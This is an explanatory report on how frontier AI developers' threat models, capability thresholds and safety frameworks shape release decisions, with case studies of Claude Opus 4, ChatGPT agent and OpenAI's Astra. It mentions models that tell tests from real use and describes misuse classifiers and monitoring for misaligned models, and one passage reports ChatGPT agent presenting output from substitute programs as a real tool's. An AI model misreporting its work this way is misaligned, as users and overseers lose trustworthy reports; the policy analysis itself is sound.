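# The gap between AI risk threat models and the decisions that follow them

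## What is an AI threat model, and what decision is it meant to change?

An AI threat model is a written account of how an AI system could contribute to a serious harm. It covers who or what would cause the harm, the steps involved, and what the system would add. The method comes from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts work out in advance how an attacker might proceed. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now write threat models for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research or escapes its developers' control.

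These companies must decide whether to release each new model, to whom and with what protections, and occasionally whether to continue training it. A threat model is supposed to inform these decisions, and three terms describe how. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company must have stronger protections. Safeguards are the protections a company uses: training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that scan conversations for misuse), limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of the company's restrictions. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, the company will have stated safeguards in place or pause the work until it does.

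Developers set all this out in a published policy called a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three developers belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The group's report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that the if-then form lets a company plan for abilities no model has yet, without paying for safeguards too early or rushing to add them too late.

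### From a scenario to a threshold

Biological weapons make a good worked example because almost everyone covers them. Of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven include biological weapons or a broader category that contains them. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

The scenario starts from an observation in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and might cause a pandemic. Few people have that expertise, but a language model that guided a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures would make it much less scarce. In this threat model, the actor is a novice with bad intentions, the steps are obtaining, producing and releasing a known agent, and the language model supplies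 the know-how. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can develop such a scenario by starting from a catastrophe and asking how AI might help, or by starting from what a model can do and asking who might abuse it.

Which ability matters depends on the actor. Meta, for instance, has separate scenarios for small cells with low or moderate skills and for well-resourced groups of experts. An explanation of standard procedures may help a novice a great deal but adds little for an expert team. For the novice, the relevant ability is therefore uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models might soon provide what the company called "novice uplift". A model could answer every question in a biology exam and still give little uplift if the same answers are in textbooks or if the hard part is the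 hands-on work.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the underlying reasoning into a formula:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The AI's contribution is the value of this product with the model minus its value without it. In an invented example, twenty attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, give 0.02 expected successes a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and triples each one's chance of success, the figure rises sixfold to 0.12, even if the harm from each success stays the same.

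Anterola and colleagues worked through an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, but judged the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without estimating their likelihood or severity, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards. They recommend combining scenarios with these estimates.

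Next comes the test. Nobody can run the scenario itself, so testers use stand-ins. When Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to METR's comparison, it ran uplift trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. An uplift trial comes closest to the threat model, since it compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. Its result still depends on who counts as a novice and how much time and money the novice gets. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes standard profiles of the adversary for this reason, and cites an earlier review in which no company's report on a model met a common set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. ("CBRN" stands for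 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Someone then has to set a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares this to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. OpenAI's threshold is met when a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's is met when a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe. These thresholds depend mostly on the words "meaningful" and "significantly", and neither company attaches a number to them.

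The companies also measure the help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Microsoft with the tools available now. Microsoft's comparison tests marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models or existing tools already create. This baseline moves, so a model can stay below the threshold simply because a competitor released something similar last month, which can't happen with a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that many small steps of this kind could add up to "risk creep".

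The company judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and a formal decision that it has is called a designation. Tests often do not settle the question. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies' tests in 2025 could not rule out that models would give novices meaningful help, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a company treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule out the ability, the designation is precautionary.

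### Where the practice came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September, and METR published an explanation of the idea a week later. METR asked for five things: limits (which observations would show that continuing is unsafe), protections, evaluation, a planned response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability. It expected such a policy to change decisions because a company writing one must name the abilities its present safeguards could not handle, and then knows which tests to run and which safeguards to build first. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

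OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework late in 2023. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* included the same idea, under the name "responsible capability scaling", as the first of its nine practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea turned it into a voluntary international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in them when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that threshold.

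Four more companies signed later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. An earlier METR index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and four others as having published no framework, while IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI governance or safety.

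### Four places where the link can break

A company can publish a framework and still leave its threat models without effect on what it does.

A framework may describe a threat without setting a threshold for it. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk but wrote that the threshold was not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without having set one, as Anterola and colleagues note, though it kept testing for the capability. Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds.

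A threshold may also lack a stated consequence. xAI's framework presents thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which leaves it free not to. Since February 2026, Anthropic has paired its thresholds with recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, points out that the company does not commit to following these on its own, though it keeps some firm commitments, including safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores rate the written frameworks, and a company's practice can be better or worse. The Future of Life Institute's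 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks were fuller by July 2026 but still had "weak teeth", partly because some do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

A company may also promise a response and not deliver it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice across the industry. This is an overall expert judgement, not a count of broken promises, which would be hard to make from outside the companies. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but Anterola and colleagues find that companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for third parties to verify whether a breach has occurred.

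Finally, a company may do exactly what its framework calls for, but for another reason. It might hold back a model because it is short of computing power, or add monitoring because a regulator asked or because something went wrong the month before. This is the hardest of these failures to detect, because anyone who only compares the promise with the action will count it as a success for the threat model.

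### Outcomes and causes

To compare cases it helps to sort what followed each risk finding into one of four decision outcomes:

- Stopped: the company gives up the release or the training.
- Delayed: the company goes ahead later than it had planned.
- Released with added safeguards or limits: the model comes out, but with new protections, fewer functions or a restricted group of users.
- Unchanged: the company releases the same model to the same people with the same protections as before the finding.

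An unchanged decision is not necessarily a failure. METR originally argued that development should continue where the feared abilities have not appeared, and a framework that halted every model would be useless. An unchanged decision suggests a failure when the finding was serious and the framework called for further action.

The scale doesn't measure why the company acted. A document changed a decision only if the company would have decided differently without it, and nobody observes what the company would have done. A correlation between strict frameworks and strict safeguards is weak evidence of such a change, because leaders who worry about biological weapons will probably both write a demanding framework and insist on strong safeguards, even if nobody opens the framework again. An observer could also miss a real effect. Anthropic counts it as a past success of its policy that it worked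 as a "forcing function", pushing staff to meet goals in time. If so, a team might build its safeguards a year before they are needed and the model might then come out on schedule, so an observer looking only at release week would see no effect.

Four kinds of public evidence bear on the counterfactual, and an episode from August 2026 shows how much some of them can establish. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and security.

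Timing is the easiest to check, because a finding that came after a decision cannot have caused it. Here, both the finding and a security incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came before the decision, so timing does not show which one caused it. OpenAI's stated reasons do not show this either, because it named both. Even a company that names only its framework has an interest in appearing to follow its own rules, so a stated reason is stronger evidence when the company gave it before the decision or when it is awkward to admit.

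When a company accepts a burden to make a change, it shows that it was serious about the change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the new monitoring at about 20% in computing overhead, which suggests it was more than a gesture. That figure doesn't show which of the two events OpenAI was responding to. Internal accounts, such as memos, court filings and the testimony of former staff, are the closest we can get to knowing what a company would have done without a finding, since they can reveal what it had planned beforehand and who argued for changing the plan. But such accounts are rare, and the people who supply them usually have a stake in the story. The best evidence of a threat model's influence would be a dated plan to release, followed by a finding and then a burdensome change of plan that no incident, law or competitor explains.

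## What do the frameworks require when a threshold is crossed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each have a threshold for the same threat, in which someone with modest skills uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Their policies differ on what the company must do when a model crosses that threshold, who decides whether it has done enough, and whether the requirements cover a model that only employees use.

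Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. OpenAI's framework is a year older. OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, but Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting its safety rules.

### One biological threshold in four policies

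OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold both concern people with a basic technical background. A model reaches Google's threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Meta asks whether releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to complex chemical or biological work by small groups with low or moderate skills.

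| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, plus strong security | Protections at least as strong as the present ones | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level", plus adequate security | Safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| By when | Safeguards before external release, security during development | Continuously | Safeguards before external release, security during development | Before external release |
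| Who decides | The CEO or someone the CEO names | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who can overrule | The board | Nobody named, though some decisions need board approval | Nobody named | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight |
| Do misuse safeguards cover internal use? | No | Not specified | No | Unclear at this level |

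OpenAI's staff can meet the requirement by showing that at least one of three things blocks every plausible route to the harm: the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), monitoring catches misusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI lists measures that could support each claim but does not commit to any of them, and it sets no standard for passing in advance.

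Anthropic has treated its leading models as past this threshold since May 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues, so its policy describes protections to maintain. These include misuse classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. The policy also recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

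Google starts earlier, with an alert threshold set somewhat below the main one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close the danger is and draw up a response plan. When it reaches the main threshold, they must write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Google also recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing the model's weights. It can accept weaker security if it judges its existing measures adequate, for instance because they match what others apply to similar models.

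Meta is the only one of the four to set numerical thresholds for its biological safeguards. On a test called BioTIER, which contains information that could support weapons development, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreak attacks. The second threshold allows unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests under attack. Meta presents these numbers as an illustration and says it may raise them where the risk is greater.

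The gap for internal use follows from the threat model, in which the attacker is a member of the public. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk from its own employees. Meta's position is less clear, because Meta defines deployment to include internal use but promises biological safeguards only before deploying a model "externally".

Internal use matters more when the danger comes from the model itself. At its High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. Google requires a review before high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any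 it has already analysed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California and EU law, covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI reserves its High and Critical levels for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to laboratory tools.

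OpenAI may train a High model, test it and use it internally if the required security is in place, and needs misuse safeguards only before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 text does not specify those safeguards. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified them, and adds that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, counted the missing response to Critical capabilities among the framework's weaknesses and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

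This gap became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The framework calls for extra safeguards on any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The instruction to halt applies when a model reaches that level, but the framework does not make clear whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching it.

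Acting on the same doubt is much less disruptive at the High level. OpenAI can treat a model as High to be on the safe side and reuse safeguards it built for earlier releases, but a precautionary Critical designation could stop a training run. A company facing that consequence has a strong reason to ask for more proof before designating a model Critical.

### Who recommends, who approves and who oversees

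At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. It then recommends releasing the model, testing further or adding safeguards. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

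Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, receive the decision only after it is made. A board can ordinarily overrule its chief executive whatever a safety policy says, but it can prevent a release only if it learns of the plan in time.

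Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessment under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer, who must approve a release. Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its internal governance in a single paragraph, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people who judge the risk are also responsible for the product's launch date.

Weak independent oversight is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, examined the decision rules in twelve frameworks. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored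 highest on oversight by a board committee, at 90% each.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Three of the four companies may take their rivals' behaviour into account when they decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI can lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group separately considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and it has no duty to announce this.

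Google allows a similar comparison in its ordinary risk assessment. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. It doesn't have to announce that it has reasoned this way or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic permits arguments from marginal risk but makes them harder to use. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high, the report must also compare the company's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

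Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match their protections or wait until it can. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so crossing the biological threshold does not trigger them.

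Meta's framework has no clause for relaxing safeguards in this way. Competitors can still affect its test results, because its uplift studies use a baseline that includes existing AI models and so changes as new models are released.

The argument for such clauses is that attackers will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, a company that restricts its own model inconveniences honest users and prevents few attacks. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

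Stelling and colleagues object that these clauses tie safety standards to what the industry does, regardless of the absolute level of risk. OpenAI's conditions partly limit this problem. If every company had to stay more protective than the rival it cited, standards could fall towards those of the least careful company but not below them. This limit would offer little protection if that company had no safeguards.

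### Why the levels are hard to compare

These clauses also depend on a company being able to tell where its rivals' models stand. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into common terms and found this difficult even where the wording is similar. At the lower biological level, all three companies describe help for people without expert skills. At the upper level, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe something like expert-level help, but Google has no equivalent, and OpenAI has published no tests that show when a model would reach it.

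The thresholds also differ in that OpenAI's measure what a model enables someone to do, while Google's measure how much additional harm to expect. A model might give novices enough help to count as High at OpenAI but stay below Google's threshold because few people would try to use it to cause harm.

The companies' verdicts differ. Anterola and colleagues report that Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biological threshold. Earlier that year, OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, and Anthropic had likewise treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached Anthropic's threshold. The verdicts alone don't show whether Gemini was less dangerous, Google used a more demanding standard, or Google was less cautious about inconclusive results.

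Better tests would help, but biology is a hard case. Anterola and colleagues break down P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, into stages that must all go right:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing those before it. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 50% chance of finding a workable plan and then a 2% chance of completing the laboratory work, so the overall chance is 1%. A model that guarantees a workable plan raises the overall chance to 2%, while a model that instead raises the chance of completing the laboratory work to 10% raises the overall chance to 5%. Most existing tests focus on the stages where the main barrier is information, so they could rate the first model as more dangerous than the second. Some later stages, where the consequences could be greatest, have no agreed tests of what AI adds.

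Companies do not all set thresholds for the same risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks, so its framework required safeguards. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so its policy did not require a response.

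One proposal is a common minimum threshold that every company measures in the same way. Companies would have to agree on both the wording of the threshold and the tests for it, but each could still set a stricter threshold for itself.

### The argument over discretion

Expressions such as "acceptable level" and "sufficiently minimize" leave the decisive judgement to the company, and so do the promises to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50% for their commitment to pause if their safeguards fall short, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, one of the top four, promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

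These scores partly reflect the method, since the researchers deliberately gave "we may" fewer points than "we will". Two of the four firmest commitments in the study have also become weaker since it was scored. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, and Meta has replaced "Stop" at its highest level with "Develop with Mitigations".

The companies have a serious argument for flexibility, because they cannot describe in advance abilities that no model yet has. For example, until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" actors such as expert-backed teams. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April that many existing models already did so if the wording was taken literally, but it considered this reading a poor guide to the danger it had in mind. The new threshold covers models that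 can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. A company bound to the old wording would have had to act on a threshold that it no longer thought measured the right thing.

Fixed procedures can also backfire. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of testing every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of better ones.

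But the Anthropic example also supports the critics. Anthropic decided not to apply its own threshold as written, and then rewrote it. That may well have been the right decision, but a company looking for an excuse to release a model could do the same, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. This also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

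Outsiders can check some promises, such as whether Meta reports the refusal rates it set as a standard, or whether OpenAI releases a model it has designated High without describing any safeguards. But they cannot judge whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk when the company holds most of the evidence.

Stelling and colleagues point out that independent auditors could make up for loose wording by checking what a company does. Such checks are limited so far. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Its policy requires outside experts to examine the reasoning in a Risk Report only if the Trust asks for it, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. A decision about the biological threshold can therefore go ahead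 without outside experts examining the reasoning behind it.

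## How often has crossing a threshold changed a release?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each announced that a new model had reached one of their thresholds or alert levels, or that they could not show it was below one. They released all of these models, usually with protections that earlier models lacked. No publicly known crossing has permanently stopped a release.

Each row of the table records the first time a company applied a given level in a given field. The table includes Google's alerts, which are set below its main thresholds.

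| Date | Model | Level | Company's finding | Safeguards added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons | Could not rule it out (precautionary) | Misuse classifiers, tighter protection of weights | Released with added safeguards |
| By August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's cyber alert | Alert reached, main threshold not reached | Unspecified mitigations, more frequent testing | Released, timing of safeguards unclear |
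| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence (precautionary) | Two-stage monitoring, account bans, rewards for finding jailbreaks | Released with added safeguards |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's alert for biological and similar weapons | Alert reached, main threshold undecided (precautionary) | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring, account limits | Released with added safeguards |
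| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity | Treated as High | Layered protections announced in December 2025 | Released with added safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | Threshold reached | Stronger misuse protections, monitoring for misaligned actions | Released with added safeguards |

Five of the six releases clearly came with added safeguards. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions mitigations without describing or dating them. None of the first five models has a documented delay. Astra's release followed a longer series of decisions in August 2026, which need separate treatment.

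Many later models reached the same levels, and the companies released those too. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (the report on abilities, tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model) repeats the precautionary biology designation from ChatGPT agent almost word for word. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treated the new models in ChatGPT as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Google's cyber alert recurred with Gemini 3 Pro. It recurred again with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Google kept its existing mitigations both times, so these two outcomes count as unchanged on the four-step scale.

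The count covers three companies and leaves out Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It also misses safeguards that a company adopts without a designation. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, describes a basic policy of refusing clearly harmful requests, with extra emphasis on weapons. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but the count omits this decision because Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the model to cross.

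### Why most designations are precautionary

Astra is the only model in the table whose developer says it has reached a main threshold. The way companies test helps explain this. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is above. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run, partly because they usually involve trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

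When a model fails a rule-out test, the company therefore doesn't know whether the model has reached the threshold, and it may have no test that could settle the question. Its next step depends on what its policy requires when the answer is uncertain. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says that Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Without the second condition, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its ordinary protections while it continued testing.

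### Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) was Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards its policy required at the threshold for biological and similar weapons. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the launch as the first real test of Anthropic's 2023 pledge to hold back certain models until it had suitable safeguards.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would mean acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was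 below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

That caution was reasonable for such small groups. Anthropic reported an uncertainty of 13 percentage points on each average, and the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the internet group had scored 22% instead of 25%. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4, which is below the upper line. The trial could therefore have cleared the model but could not have shown that it was over the threshold.

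Other results pointed in different directions:

- In two long virology tasks, the model had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the threshold out and scores above 80% as a sign that a model had reached it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.
- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did better than experts on 17. The level of concern was 27, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 18.
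- Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found errors that would have defeated many real attackers.
- A virology test with images had stopped being useful, because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the expert average.

Anthropic also admitted that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift. Experts disagreed about how much of a barrier hands-on laboratory skill is.

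Anthropic decided to prepare the safeguards after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not in response to these results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company expected a model to be near the threshold soon. It chose to protect its next most advanced model whether or not testing had shown a need, partly to gain practice. By October 2024, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had already set out a plan for access controls, real-time classifiers, later monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks.

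The threshold itself is a more likely cause. It gave Anthropic's staff a reason to build the safeguards before any model clearly needed them, and the safeguards closely match the threat model behind the threshold. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need help with many steps over a long period, so the new classifiers, which read users' messages and the model's answers as they appear, target long chains of assistance rather than single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. At first they covered only biological weapons. A company worried mainly about embarrassing headlines might well have started by blocking single alarming answers.

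Anthropic paired the classifiers with rewards for finding jailbreaks and exemptions for vetted users, both of which its policy still describes. To protect the weights, it required two people to authorise access and limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. The weight files are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, giving security staff a chance to notice a theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions and to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing power, but gave no figure for either.

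Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time and under the same policy, but gave it only the ordinary protections. Its uplift ratio was 1.7, and Deloitte's specialists found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic had simply become more cautious in May 2025, it would probably have applied the new safeguards to both models. The decision on Sonnet 4 still took some judgement, because the model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, between the two lines, where Anthropic's own rules called for additional evaluation.

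### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made its first High designation in biology, on less striking test results. The model was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI designated it High anyway because the company's earlier models were already "on the cusp". Each improvement since then had looked minor, but enough of them together could take a model past the threshold. This reasoning addresses the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum had warned about.

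The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It achieved OpenAI's best score so far on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, but remained below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs. It improved most clearly at finding and combining scattered information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.

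The agent was also unreliable. When it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

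*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, concluded that the agent performed much like o3 on tests of dangerous abilities. It identified a more important change in OpenAI's argument for release. OpenAI could previously argue that its models lacked dangerous abilities, but now it was relying on its safeguards to make a possibly dangerous model safe, so any weakness in them mattered much more.

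OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical instructions on biology that could be used for good or harm. It also added two-stage monitoring of every conversation. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Staff could also ban users and, in extreme cases, alert the police.

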